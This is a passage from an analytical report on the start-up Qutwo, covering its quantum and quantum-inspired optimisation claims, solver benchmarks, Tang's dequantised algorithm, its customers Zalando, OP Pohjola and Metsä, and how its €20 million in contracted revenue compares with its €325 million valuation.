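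In *Lead/Principal Platform Architect*, an advertisement for the person who would design the core of Qutwo OS, Qutwo said the platform should work with quantum machines from IBM, IQM, IonQ, D-Wave and Quantinuum. These machines do not all accept the same instructions. D-Wave is best known for quantum annealers, which take the numbers in a QUBO almost directly, while the other four companies' machines run circuits. Qutwo therefore wanted an architect who knew OpenQASM, QIR or something similar. These are common formats for describing quantum programs, which other software can then translate for a particular machine.

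Customers can already rent time on machines from all five manufacturers, so the list does not mean that Qutwo has a special agreement with any of them. It is better evidence of Qutwo's plans than of what it had built.

Research papers and benchmarks would show more. A useful benchmark would give the type and size of the problem, the hardware, the running time, the cost and the quality of the answer, and compare the results with those of a good classical solver given the same time. Qutwo intends to run such tests. It wanted its algorithms researcher to run quantum algorithms on real hardware and measure them against classical alternatives, and it advertised for a research head who would publish (*Lead R&D, Quantum and AI*). Its careers page also mentions published research and talks at leading conferences, but gives no titles or results.

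Some other companies publish more detail. D-Wave's *D‑Wave Documentation* has a section that compares its quantum computers with competing solvers. Strangeworks' *Optimization orchestration* lists the solvers the company's platform can call, including the commercial programs Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source HiGHS. A supplier will naturally choose benchmarks that make its product look good, but outsiders can try to repeat them if it publishes the details.

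Metsä's announcement confirms that Qutwo will supply Qutwo OS for wood procurement and for improving the production lines that turn large rolls of paper into finished tissue products. It doesn't name a quantum method or report any measured improvement, which is normal at the start of a project. Results from Metsä would be better evidence than anything in Qutwo's job advertisements.

### Did Qutwo have a product to sell?

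The Next Web wrote in its report on the May funding round that customers were "already paying tens of millions" for Qutwo OS. But in an advertisement that was still online after the round, Qutwo sought a product lead to take the platform "from demo to first paying customer".

The most likely explanation is that customers had signed contracts for joint development rather than for a finished platform. The Next Web mentions €20 million in "future contracts" later in its article, and Quantum Computing Report attributes the contracted revenue to "design partnerships", in which a supplier develops its product together with early customers. Qutwo could have signed large contracts for this work before anyone bought Qutwo OS as a product.

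The advertisement could also have been out of date. Qutwo has since promised access to the platform to Metsä and, as O'Dwyer reported in July, to its joint research unit with OP Pohjola. It no longer advertises the product lead or platform architect jobs, so it may have filled both. But customers in a joint project can use an early version with help from Qutwo's engineers, so access alone does not prove that the platform is ready for wider sale.

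Between February and May, Qutwo's emphasis also shifted from simulating a company's move to quantum computers, the purpose The Quantum Insider reported at launch, to sending tasks to the right hardware. The same technology could do both, since each requires estimating how a task would perform on another machine. The difference matters greatly for Qutwo's income, though, because a company might pay for a study of its future quantum needs once every few years but would use routing software every day.

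### Model compression and AI agents

Some of Qutwo's work has little to do with routing or quantum computing. In *Senior Full-Stack Engineer*, Qutwo describes "our product" as tools for compressing neural networks, combined with small online services that have high security requirements.

A language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers it learns during training, takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits. Quantisation, a compression technique, cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes by storing each parameter in 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Pruning removes the least useful parameters, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. All three techniques work on ordinary chips. Qutwo lists experience with them as useful, while for quantum computing it would accept "curiosity" instead of experience.

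Qutwo also develops AI agents, including the "lifestyle agents" it is building with Zalando. An agent is a language model that can use other software, for example to search a catalogue or place an order. The model needs no quantum method to do this. It repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and some of that text is an instruction to another program.

Agents and optimisation solve different kinds of problem. An optimiser needs a formula that scores every possible answer, and there is no agreed formula for a good outfit for a June wedding. But if a shopper asked for three items that match and cost less than €200, an agent could turn the request into a small optimisation problem and pass it to a solver. An ordinary laptop could choose from a few dozen items almost instantly.

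OP Pohjola likewise lists quantum algorithms and agent systems separately when describing what its research centre develops. Contracts for agents can therefore be evidence that large companies want AI from Qutwo, but not evidence of demand for quantum computing.

### Who made Miles?

Quantum Computing Report also credits Qutwo with developing Miles, an open-source tool for reinforcement learning, but this is almost certainly a mistake. According to PyTorch's *Miles* (2026), the tool belongs to RadixArk, a company that makes software for training and running AI models. LMSYS first announced Miles in *Introducing Miles* in November 2025, three months before Qutwo's public launch, and linked to code published under RadixArk's name. Neither source mentions Qutwo.

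Miles, which does not use quantum computing, improves language models after their main training. The model writes many answers to a set of tasks, and a program scores them, for instance by checking whether the code in an answer works. Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Miles coordinates the writing and the training across many GPUs and supplies both with the latest version of the model.

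Miles is open source, so Qutwo's engineers could have contributed code to it, and Qutwo could also be using it. Either would be much less than developing it. Quantum Computing Report listed Miles with the Zalando and OP Pohjola projects as a sign of Qutwo's commercial progress, but Miles should not count as one.

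## What is quantum-inspired computing, and when does it help?

Quantum-inspired computing uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary chips. According to The Next Web, Qutwo's customers start with a mixture of conventional and quantum-inspired methods, on the assumption that some of the work will move to quantum computers later. Until then, Qutwo depends on quantum-inspired methods, which are one of the few things that could set Qutwo OS apart from the planning software large companies already own.

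"Quantum-inspired computing" covers very different kinds of software. Some programs simulate qubits exactly, and others use tensor networks to simulate them approximately in much less memory. A company planning its deliveries would more often use an optimiser that simulates a physical process, such as the slow cooling of metal.

### Simulating qubits exactly

Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, each of which usually takes up 16 bytes. Thirty qubits therefore need about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good workstation. Fifty qubits need about 18 petabytes, a million times as much, and each further qubit doubles the total.

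A simulator starts with the numbers for a known state and changes them one operation at a time. For an operation on a single qubit, it pairs the numbers that differ only in that qubit's value and replaces each pair with two mixtures of them. With 30 qubits, the simulator has to work through 537 million pairs for nearly every operation in the program.

Exact simulation is useful for testing because engineers can check a quantum program without hardware errors and see every number in the state, which they can't do on a real machine. But it won't speed up a business calculation. Suppose a company uses 30 simulated qubits to choose among 30 projects. The simulator stores a number for each of about 1.07 billion combinations and updates them repeatedly. An ordinary program could score each combination once and be certain to find the best one, which would take about a second at a billion combinations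 per second.

### Tensor networks

Tensor networks save memory when the qubits have little to do with each other. The state of two qubits consists of four numbers, which fit in a small table. If the qubits are independent, and their own numbers are (a, b) and (c, d), the table looks like this:

| | Second qubit is 0 | Second qubit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First qubit is 0 | ac | ad |
| First qubit is 1 | bc | bd |

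The two short lists are then enough to rebuild the whole table, but no such lists exist for entangled qubits. Suppose the top left and bottom right entries, ac and bd, are both 0.707 and the others are zero. Since ad is zero, a or d must be zero, but that would make ac or bd zero too. Rebuilding this table takes two products added together, whereas independent qubits need only one.

The same idea works for a long row of qubits. If you cut the row in two, the number of products needed to connect the halves measures how entangled they are. A tensor network keeps the most important products, up to a limit χ, and drops the rest. In the simplest kind, each qubit gets a block of at most 2χ² numbers. With 50 qubits and χ set to 100, that is at most a million numbers, which take up 16 megabytes instead of 18 petabytes.

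The compression fails when entanglement is strong. An exact description of 50 qubits can need 2²⁵ products across the middle, about 34 million, and blocks that size would take up more memory than the original list. Entanglement tends to grow as a quantum program runs, especially if its operations connect distant qubits. The software can still hold χ at 100, but it then discards numbers that matter and the answer becomes less accurate. *Comparative Studies of Quantum Annealing, Digital Annealing, and Classical Solvers* (Upadhyay and Jones, 2025) cites one such case, in which D-Wave's quantum machines outperformed leading tensor-network methods at simulating disordered magnets. This result from physics is little evidence of how the methods would compare at planning delivery routes.

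The mathematics of tensor networks can also shrink the tables of numbers inside an AI model. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers, but an approximation built from 256 products needs only 2.1 million, with some loss of accuracy. This could suit Qutwo's model compression work, although its job advertisements name more conventional techniques. Researchers have also tried tensor networks as optimisers, but *Comparative analysis of classical and quantum inspired solvers* (2025) says a thorough comparison with other approaches is still missing.

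### Annealing and bifurcation

Simulated annealing is the oldest and simplest of the physics-based optimisers. It copies the way a metal settles into an orderly structure as it cools. It does not draw on quantum physics, although suppliers often sell it alongside methods that do. The program starts with some plan and tries a small change, such as switching one decision from no to yes. It accepts any change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises the cost by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers.

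The three-project QUBO in the previous section shows why accepting a worse plan can help. The best choice was a and c, with a cost of −5. Suppose the search starts at b and c, with a cost of −4. Adding a raises the cost to −1, and dropping b or c raises it to 2, so a program that accepted only improvements would stay there. Simulated annealing can add a anyway and then drop b, which leads to the best plan. At a temperature of 3, the program accepts the first step, which raises the cost by 3, with probability exp(−1), or 37%. The probability falls to 5% at a temperature of 1 and 0.25% at 0.5. Cooling too fast can therefore leave the program stuck at b and c, while cooling too slowly wastes time on bad plans.

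Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, which the company markets as quantum-inspired, uses essentially the same acceptance rule. Its advantage comes from its engineering. According to Upadhyay and Jones, it runs on GPUs, checks changes to all the decisions in parallel and searches at several temperatures at once. A product sold as "quantum-inspired" may therefore be a fast version of a method from the 1980s, but that is no reason to reject it if it produces good plans.

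Simulated bifurcation has a real quantum ancestor. Goto, Tatsumura and Dixon devised it as an ordinary method inspired by a quantum optimisation scheme, according to *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026). It treats each decision as a ball that can roll left for no or right for yes. In one common version, and leaving aside the value of each decision on its own, the force on ball i is

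−(a₀ − a)xᵢ + c Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the position of ball i, and the first term pulls it back to the middle. The second term adds up the pushes from the other balls. The strengths of these pushes, Jᵢⱼ, come from the cost formula, so the balls for two overlapping projects push each other to opposite sides. The program slowly raises a from zero to a₀, which weakens the pull to the middle until the pushes drive the balls against walls at −1 and 1. It then records which side each ball ended up on.

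All the balls move at the same time, whereas basic simulated annealing changes one decision and then recalculates the effect on the others. Most of the work in simulated bifurcation is multiplying a table of numbers by a list, which GPUs do very quickly. However, Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* that the method struggles when each decision affects few others and the search contains many dead ends like b and c above. They propose running several linked copies of the search so that one can help another out of a dead end, and their version did better on such problems.

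None of these optimisers is best at everything. *Performance of quantum annealing inspired algorithms for combinatorial optimization problems*, by Zeng, Cui and colleagues, tested several on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The networks had up to 20,000 points, and the ranking changed with the type of network, its size and the measure of success. Upadhyay and Jones cite another comparison in which simulated bifurcation won on one type of problem, the Digital Annealer on another and a D-Wave service that combines ordinary and quantum processors on a third. Results like these are probably the best argument for software like Qutwo OS, because a customer who buys only one solver will sometimes have the wrong one for the problem.

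### How Ewin Tang removed a quantum speed-up

Theorists use "quantum-inspired" in a different sense, to mean an ordinary algorithm that they developed by studying a quantum one. The best-known example generates recommendations, such as films a customer might like.

An online shop can represent its customers' tastes as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, where most of the entries are unknown. If each customer's taste is a mixture of a few basic tastes, the table compresses well using the same sum of products as tensor networks. A table with a million customers and 100,000 products has 100 billion entries, but with ten basic tastes it takes 11 million numbers to describe. Mathematicians call the number of basic tastes the rank, k.

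In March 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm that could produce a recommendation in time that grew with k and with the logarithm of the table's size, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). The best ordinary algorithms known then took time that grew with the numbers of customers and products themselves. The quantum algorithm was therefore exponentially faster, and it was one of the strongest examples of what quantum computers might do for machine learning.

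Ewin Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for recommending products, but found one that did. The quantum algorithm was fast only if the data was already stored in a tree of running totals. Suppose a customer's scores for four products are 3, 0, 4 and 0. The bottom of the tree holds their squares, 9, 0, 16 and 0. The level above holds the sums for each half, 9 and 16, and the top holds the total, 25. An ordinary program can start at the top and choose branches at random in proportion to their totals, so it picks the first product 36% of the time and the third 64% of the time. With a million products, it needs only about 20 steps.

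Tang realised that this tree is nearly as useful to an ordinary computer as to a quantum one. Tang's algorithm uses the tree to randomly pick a few rows and columns, favouring those with large entries. It finds the main patterns in this smaller table, which are close to those in the full table, and then uses more random picks to choose a product. The algorithm never reads the whole table, and doubling the number of products adds just one level to the tree.

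The result removed the quantum algorithm's exponential speed-up, but Tang's algorithm was still much slower in other respects. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) gives its proven running time as roughly k¹²/ε¹², where k is the number of basic tastes and ε is the error allowed. With ten basic tastes and an error of 0.1, that is 10²⁴ operations, which would take a computer doing a billion a second more than 30 million years.

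The assumptions are also demanding. The shop must keep its data in the tree, which is reasonable if it updates the tree as ratings arrive. It must also know a fixed fraction of all the entries in the table, however large the table grows, which Tang calls impractical. MovieLens, a public dataset that researchers often use for tests, has 100,000 ratings from 611 people for 9,724 films, or 1.7% of the possible entries.

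Arrazola and colleagues, most of them at the quantum computing company Xanadu, tested this family of algorithms and found them far faster than the proofs suggested. They were still slower than a direct calculation on both of the real data sets in the study:

| Data | Quantum-inspired | Direct calculation | Typical error of the quantum-inspired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens ratings | 155.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 71% |
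| 474 shares from the S&P 500 | 114 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 74% |
| Artificial table, 40,000 by 20,000, rank 5 | 2,470 seconds | 5,193 seconds | 8.7% |

The quantum-inspired method was faster than the direct calculation on the artificial table, where the researchers had chosen a very low rank. It spent about 1,489 of its 2,470 seconds preparing the data for random picks. If a company did that in advance, the method would be about five times as fast as the direct calculation. But few companies have data this tidy. The researchers wrote the programs in Python for clarity, so a faster version might narrow the gap on real data.

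Theorists have since improved Tang's approach and found its limit. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) compares how often quantum and ordinary algorithms have to look up their data. A quantum algorithm needs about ρ look-ups, where ρ² is roughly the number of important patterns in the table, and the best ordinary algorithm of Tang's type needs about ρ⁴. If ρ is 100, the quantum algorithm needs about 100 look-ups and the ordinary one about 100 million. The team, at the bank JPMorganChase, proved that no ordinary algorithm of this type can do substantially better in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof.

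On those worst-case tables, the ordinary algorithm has little or no advantage over reading every entry. The proof therefore allows for a large quantum advantage on some problems, if someone builds a machine that can load the data quickly enough. For a company buying software today, Tang's work is mainly a reason to be careful about claims that a quantum method is "exponentially faster". Such a claim means little until someone has looked hard for an ordinary method that uses the same assumptions.

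### Tests against conventional solvers

Most companies with planning problems already have access to good conventional solvers, such as Gurobi, a leading commercial one, and CP-SAT, which is free. Unlike these solvers, annealing and bifurcation can't prove that a plan is the best, so they are worth using only if they find better plans or find good ones sooner.

Upadhyay and Jones, who work at the Copenhagen company Molecular Quantum Solutions, got an unfavourable result for quantum-inspired methods. The company has no obvious reason to want that result. They compared Fujitsu's Digital Annealer with four conventional solvers running on a 48-core server. The task was to find the cheapest series of chemical reactions that produces a given substance. Twelve of the reaction networks came from patents, and Upadhyay and Jones made up three more, much larger and more tangled, that were meant to be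 hard for the conventional solvers to handle.

| Solver | Average cost, patent networks | Time | Average cost, artificial networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 132.4 | under 0.02 s | 455.7 | 3,529 s |
| CP-SAT | 132.4 | under 0.02 s | 455.7 | 3,531 s |
| HiGHS | 132.4 | under 0.02 s | 460.3 | 3,531 s |
| SCIP | 132.4 | under 0.02 s | 1,170.7 | 3,530 s |
| Digital Annealer | 135.3 | 20.6 s | 1,842.0 | 2,001 s |

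On the patent networks, a more compact way of writing the problem cut the Digital Annealer's average cost to 132.5 but raised its time to 30.6 seconds. On the artificial networks, the conventional solvers ran for almost an hour, and the best of them found plans that cost a quarter as much as the Digital Annealer's. The Digital Annealer was then given a good plan that Gurobi had found in 100 seconds, and could not improve on it. In a separate test on mRNA design, Gurobi was the fastest solver at every problem size.

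The reaction problem suits conventional solvers because its costs and rules are simple sums, with no extra cost or saving for particular pairs of decisions. It is much more awkward to write as a QUBO, because the amount of each reaction must be encoded as a string of yes-or-no decisions. The version that the Digital Annealer solved had an average of 11,540 such decisions for the artificial networks. Many supply problems have the same structure. If Metsä's wood procurement resembles the typical version described in the previous section, Gurobi would be hard to beat on it.

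*A Novel Solver for QUBO Problems* (2025) describes a more favourable test, run by the developers of a solver called QIS3. The task was to assign yes or no to each variable so that as many groups of three as possible contained both answers. Each solver had one second. QIS3 and Gurobi tied on problems with 100 variables. On the largest problems, with up to 1,000 variables, QIS3 did best, and its developers report that it beat a group of classical methods by 35% or more.

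That lead depends heavily on which classical methods are in the comparison. At 1,000 variables, QIS3 scored −5,644, where lower is better. Neal, D-Wave's free program for simulated annealing, scored −5,640 on ordinary chips, a difference of less than 0.1%. Another version of simulated annealing was in the group that did badly. The one-second limit also favours methods that start quickly, since Gurobi first spends time simplifying the problem. A bank that prices trades in a second might need a fast start, but a forest company planning next month's felling can let its solver run overnight.

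Koch, Bernal Neira and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Optimization Benchmark Library*, tested Gurobi against ABS2, a QUBO solver that runs on GPUs. The team came from universities, research institutes and companies including IBM and the energy firm E.ON. One test problem, from sales planning, is to divide a company's customers between two divisions so that each gets exactly half the sales of every product. ABS2 was very fast on small versions but solved none with seven or more products, which means at least 60 customers. Gurobi, given an hour on eight processor cores, solved some with seven products but none with eight products and 70 customers. The study gives ABS2's time limit as ten minutes in one place and an hour in another, so the comparison is only approximate. In early trials, programs written specially for this problem solved the eight-product version.

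Koch and colleagues also measured how much some problems grow when converted to QUBOs. One communications network design problem went from 1,211 variables to 46,330, and a quantum-inspired solver would have to be very good to make up for the increase.

### How a weak baseline makes a method look good

The baseline is whatever a new method has to beat. A developer usually knows the new method very well and spends weeks tuning it, but runs the rival with its standard settings, so the new method can win without anyone cheating.

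One common mistake is to make the rival solver work on a translated version of the problem, as with the QUBOs in the previous section. *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2025) examined a claim that a partly quantum algorithm was faster than CPLEX, a commercial solver similar to Gurobi. The problems multiplied three decisions together, which CPLEX could not accept directly, and translating them made it slow. In the paper's own tests on similar problems, simulated bifurcation beat both CPLEX and the partly quantum algorithm. On one type with 100 variables, the partly quantum algorithm found a very slightly better answer, but simulated bifurcation took half as long.

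This result favours a quantum-inspired method, but it has its own weaknesses. Several of the researchers work for Quantumz.io, a company that develops such solvers. The original problems were not public, so the team created its own, but it took CPLEX's results from the earlier study. CPLEX and simulated bifurcation were therefore not tested on the same problems. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison shows how easily selective reporting can produce a winner, and they don't claim to have found the best method. They also found that well-tuned simulated annealing was enough to beat the partly quantum algorithm.

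A test can also compare the time one solver takes to find an answer with the time another takes to prove that its answer is the best. In one of Koch and colleagues' tests, Gurobi took 13 hours to solve a problem with 41 yes-or-no values, but it had found the best answer after 6 hours and 47 minutes and spent the rest of the time on the proof. *Embedding-Aware Noise Modeling of Quantum Annealing* (2025) reports that simulated annealing and Gurobi reached essentially the same answers at every size tested, but on the larger problems Gurobi hit a one-hour limit before finishing its proof. A chart of running times alone would make annealing look far better, even if Gurobi had found the same answer early.

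Luck matters too, because annealing and bifurcation make random choices and can give a different answer each time. Reporting only the best run hides all the failures. A fairer measure is the time needed to have a 99% chance of at least one good answer:

time per run × log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Suppose one solver takes a second per run and succeeds 10% of the time. It needs about 44 runs, or 44 seconds. Another takes five seconds but succeeds 90% of the time, so it needs two runs, or ten seconds. The solver that looks five times faster is actually more than four times slower. Tuziemski and colleagues use this measure and argue that the time should include moving data and tuning the settings.

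Hardware can distort a comparison in the same way. Upadhyay and Jones mention an older test in which the Digital Annealer was about 100 times faster than simulated annealing and a related method on problems where every decision affected every other. But the Digital Annealer ran on a purpose-built chip, while the other methods each used a single processor core. A modern server with dozens of cores would narrow the lead. On problems where each decision affected only a few others, the Digital Annealer had no clear advantage even with its specialized hardware.

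These tests suggest that quantum-inspired optimisers are most likely to help when a problem consists naturally of yes-or-no decisions, has few strict rules, and the quality of a solution depends on many pairs of decisions. They are also more likely to help when the user wants a good answer quickly and doesn't need proof that it is the best. Choosing investments can fit that description, because the risk of each one depends on how it moves with all the others. Wood supply and delivery planning usually have many strict rules, which conventional solvers handle directly.

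Qutwo does not appear to have published any comparison between its quantum-inspired methods and Gurobi, CP-SAT or another strong conventional solver. Its customers may see private results, but those can also rely on a weak baseline. Suppose a company plans its deliveries by hand and spends €10,000 a day on them, and Qutwo OS finds a plan that costs €9,000. The company saves €1,000 a day. But if Gurobi would have found a plan for €8,950, the saving came from replacing manual planning with a good solver, and the quantum-inspired method added nothing. Qutwo could still charge for the improvement, but any competent consultancy with a Gurobi licence could offer the same service.

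## Who are the customers, and what have they committed to?

Qutwo's three publicly named customers are Zalando, OP Pohjola and Metsä Group. Ordinary computers can do the work in all three projects. Neither Qutwo nor its customers appear to have published a price or a measured result.

| | Zalando | OP Pohjola | Metsä Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | May 2026 or earlier | May 2026 or earlier | 2026, probably after May |
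| Task | Shopping assistants called "lifestyle agents" | Research on risk, investment and fraud | Buying wood, making tissue products |
| What Qutwo supplies | Joint development of the agents | A custom research unit and access to Qutwo OS | Qutwo OS |
| Needs quantum methods? | No | Not for current uses | No |

### Zalando

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Qutwo News & Updates*, a digest of company announcements, describes the Zalando agents as intended for 62 million users in 29 European markets. That appears to be Zalando's entire customer base, so it is the number of people the agents could eventually reach. AI World calls the deal a design partnership, so Qutwo probably had no finished agents to deliver.

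Zalando had a shopping assistant before Qutwo existed. OpenAI, which helped build it, reports that the first version ran on GPT-3.5 and gave overly generic answers when shoppers asked for seasonal outfits or clothes for an event. The two companies responded by testing each part of the assistant separately and switching to a better language model. Neither step involved quantum computing, and more work of the same kind would probably produce a better lifestyle agent.

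The assistant had six million users in all of 2025 and ten million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Shoptalk Europe 2026* (2026). Qutwo launched in the middle of that quarter, so it probably had little to do with the increase.

ICTbusiness' *AI Is Reshaping Zalando From Within* reports that "high-value interactions", such as adding an item to a shopping bag, rose by 63% between January and June. But Zalando also gave the assistant web search, image uploads and closer links to customer support. An increase in users would also have raised the total, even without any changes to the assistant.

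To measure Qutwo's contribution, Zalando would have to give the new agent to a random half of shoppers and the old assistant to the rest. If 5.2% of shoppers with the new agent bought something, compared with 5% of those with the old assistant, the new agent would have raised the number of buyers by 4%, or 20,000 extra buyers among ten million users.

Zalando may also have closer ties to Sarlin than an ordinary customer would. It published his CV for its 2026 annual general meeting, as German companies usually do for candidates to the supervisory board, which oversees the executives. If Sarlin was a candidate, Zalando's contract is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company.

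### OP Pohjola

OP Pohjola, Finland's largest financial services group, is setting up a research unit with Qutwo in Helsinki. O'Dwyer covered it in a July/August magazine issue, but the project is older. The Next Web mentioned Qutwo's research with OP Pohjola on 6 May, and Distill Intelligence lists the unit's announcement below the funding round, apparently in reverse date order, so the announcement probably came first.

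OP Pohjola's chief executive, Timo Ritakallio, told O'Dwyer that the unit was building a team of 60 specialists. Qutwo is unlikely to be paying for all of them. At the €120,000 a year assumed earlier for Qutwo's own staff, 60 people would cost €7.2 million a year, or €21.6 million over three years, which is more than the total of about €20 million that Qutwo's customers had committed by May. OP Pohjola probably employs many of them itself, or the unit will take years to reach its planned size.

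OP Pohjola also has a Quantum and AI Research Centre, QARC, which it says it founded to work with "the leading experts in the field". QARC is probably either the joint unit under OP Pohjola's own name or a larger centre that includes it. QARC and the joint unit both study quantum computing and AI for finance with outside help, and a bank would have little reason to set up two such groups at once. But OP Pohjola's description of QARC doesn't name Qutwo, and O'Dwyer's article doesn't mention QARC.

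OP Pohjola may want to control the technology itself. It advertised for a product owner for its "Q platform", where it plans to develop quantum applications and run them in everyday use. The platform could be built on Qutwo OS, which would make Qutwo hard to replace. If OP Pohjola is building its own technology instead, Qutwo is one of several suppliers and the bank could carry on without it.

Of the planned uses, fraud detection has the weakest case for a quantum computer. A bank trains a program on past payments to score each new one, and has to decide within seconds whether to let the payment through. Suppose 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and the program catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones. The bank's staff then have to deal with about 1,000 false alarms. The bank could reduce that number with better data about customers' habits, but not with a faster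 processor.

The case for quantum computing is better in risk analysis, at least in theory. A bank simulates thousands of possible futures for interest rates and share prices and counts how often it would lose more than it can afford. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations on an ordinary computer, but only about twice as many steps with a known quantum algorithm. The advantage becomes large when a bank needs great precision, but it depends on hardware that can run long calculations with very few errors. In the meantime, banks already do the same analysis on ordinary chips.

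Investment optimisation lies somewhere in between. It suits the quantum-inspired methods in the previous section better than most business problems do, so OP Pohjola could benefit from Qutwo's current software without a quantum computer, if that software outperforms a conventional solver.

Ritakallio said that the partnership could strengthen OP Pohjola's competitive position. That gives the bank a reason to pay, but it could also limit what Qutwo earns. A bank that pays for a new fraud detection method would prefer that its rivals couldn't buy it. The contract terms are private, but if they give OP Pohjola ownership of the unit's work, or a few years of exclusive use, Qutwo can't sell that work to other banks.

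### Metsä Group

Metsä Group wants Qutwo OS to help it get more value from its wood and spend less on moving that wood from forest to mill. It also hopes to raise output on its tissue converting lines. May reports on Qutwo named Zalando and OP Pohjola but not Metsä, so Metsä probably became a customer later.

Even a small improvement could make the project worthwhile for Metsä. The company had sales of €5.8 billion in 2025, so a saving of 0.05% of sales would be €2.9 million a year. A large company can therefore have good reason to spend millions on planning software even if quantum computers never become useful.

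Conventional solvers are usually strong at problems like wood procurement, and the converting lines may not need a solver. Suppose a line runs 95% of the time, but speeding it up by 10% tears the paper so often that this drops to 85%. Output would fall by about 1.6%. To find the best speed, Metsä needs to predict when the paper will tear, which calls for sensors and machine learning.

Metsä already uses AI for tasks such as predicting forest damage and setting prices in its wood trade, so any result should be compared with what Metsä's own specialists could have achieved in the same time.

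### What is the €20 million?

Qutwo told Tech.eu in May that it had secured more than €20 million in contracted revenue since its February launch. Contracted revenue is money customers have agreed to pay. Some of it may be for work Qutwo won't do for years, so the total is a poor guide to what the company earns now.

Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract worth €6 million and pays €1 million immediately. Each year's €2 million consists of €1.4 million for development work and €600,000 for a software subscription. After three months, Qutwo could describe the same contract with four very different figures:

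| Measure | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | €6m | Everything the customer has agreed to pay |
| Cash received | €1m | What has reached the bank |
| Recognised revenue | €0.5m | What Qutwo has earned by doing a twelfth of the work |
| Annual recurring revenue | €0.6m | What the subscription brings in each year |

Investors usually value recurring revenue most highly, because customers tend to renew software they use every day. After a development project ends, the supplier has to sell another one. Qutwo hasn't published its recognised or recurring revenue, or disclosed whether customers can cancel early. A right to cancel would make the contracted total less certain.

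The reports disagree about when customers signed. The Next Web, citing the start-up news site Sifted, reports that Qutwo had signed €20 million in future contracts at launch, while Tech.eu reports that it has signed more than €20 million since. They are probably describing the same contracts, because otherwise Qutwo would have had over €40 million in contracts by May and would surely have announced that total. The earlier date is plausible because Quantum Zeitgeist reported that Qutwo already had clients on launch day. If that date is right, Qutwo may have signed very little in the three months before investors valued it at €325 million.

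The Next Web also said that customers were already paying tens of millions, which is almost certainly wrong if it means cash. To collect even €20 million in three months, Qutwo would have needed to bring in money at an annual rate of €80 million, or €1.6 million for each of its 50 or so scientists and engineers. Very few companies earn that much per employee.

The €20 million probably comes from a small number of customers. In *Deployment Strategist*, a summer 2026 job advertisement, Qutwo says it sells "multi-million euro design partnerships". If each is worth at least €2 million, €20 million covers at most about ten. If there were four equal partnerships, losing one would remove a quarter of the total. AI World includes Zalando and OP Pohjola in the €20 million, but Qutwo's energy and logistics clients at launch remain unnamed. Metsä's contract would add to the €20 million if it came later.

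### How does the price compare with revenue?

The €325 million valuation is about 16 times the contracted total. Investors more often compare a valuation with a year's revenue, and that depends on how long Qutwo's contracts last. If they add up to €20 million and the work is spread evenly, the possibilities look like this:

| Length of contracts | Revenue per year | Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue |
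|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €20m | 16 |
| 18 months | €13.3m | 24 |
| 2 years | €10m | 33 |
| 3 years | €6.7m | 49 |
| 5 years | €4m | 81 |

Three years is a reasonable guess for a large research partnership, but Qutwo calls its partnerships "multi-quarter" in its advertisement, which suggests that some are shorter. Shorter contracts would make the valuation look cheaper, but they would also come up for renewal sooner, so Qutwo would have to satisfy its customers quickly or find new ones.

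The valuation is a much higher multiple of recurring revenue. If the contracts run for three years and subscriptions make up 30% of their value, as in the example above, Qutwo has €2 million a year in recurring revenue, and the valuation is more than 160 times that. If the contracts contain no subscriptions, there is no recurring revenue to compare the valuation with.

On the three-year assumption, Qutwo would earn about €133,000 a year for each of its 50 scientists and engineers, slightly more than their assumed cost of €120,000 each. Its contracts would roughly pay for the technical team it had in May, leaving the €25 million from investors for hiring, computing time and sales.

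Published accounts would narrow these estimates, but Qutwo doesn't appear to have any yet. Preqin's *Qutwo Oy*, a profile in an investment database, gives the company's founding year as 2026. Finnish law allows a new company's first financial year to last up to 18 months, and the company then has several more months to approve and file its accounts, so they may not appear until 2027 or even 2028. Anyone will then be able to look for them in Virre, the trade register's online service (PRH's *Company search in Virre* explains how). The accounts would still leave out most of the €20 million, because they show revenue only as the company earns it.

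### Is Qutwo a software company or a consultancy?

Qutwo currently works much like a consultancy, which needs more staff for each new project. It wants to become a software company, which can sell the same program to many customers at little extra cost.

Sifted has called Qutwo the "Palantir of quantum computing". Palantir is an American company that sells data analysis software to governments and large businesses. It became known for sending engineers to work in customers' offices, where they adapted the software and learned what to build next. For years, sceptics called it a consultancy with good marketing. It eventually turned much of that work into standard products, but its first profitable year was 2023, 20 years after it was founded.

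The comparison fits the way Qutwo sells. In its Deployment Strategist advertisement, the company promises to put its engineers "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the customer's, and lists Palantir among the places where a suitable candidate might have worked. Much like a manager at a consultancy, the person hired would define the customer's problem, lead the joint team and look for more work to sell before the current project ends. Qutwo's *Senior AI Engineer* advertisement also describes engineers building machine learning systems alongside customers.

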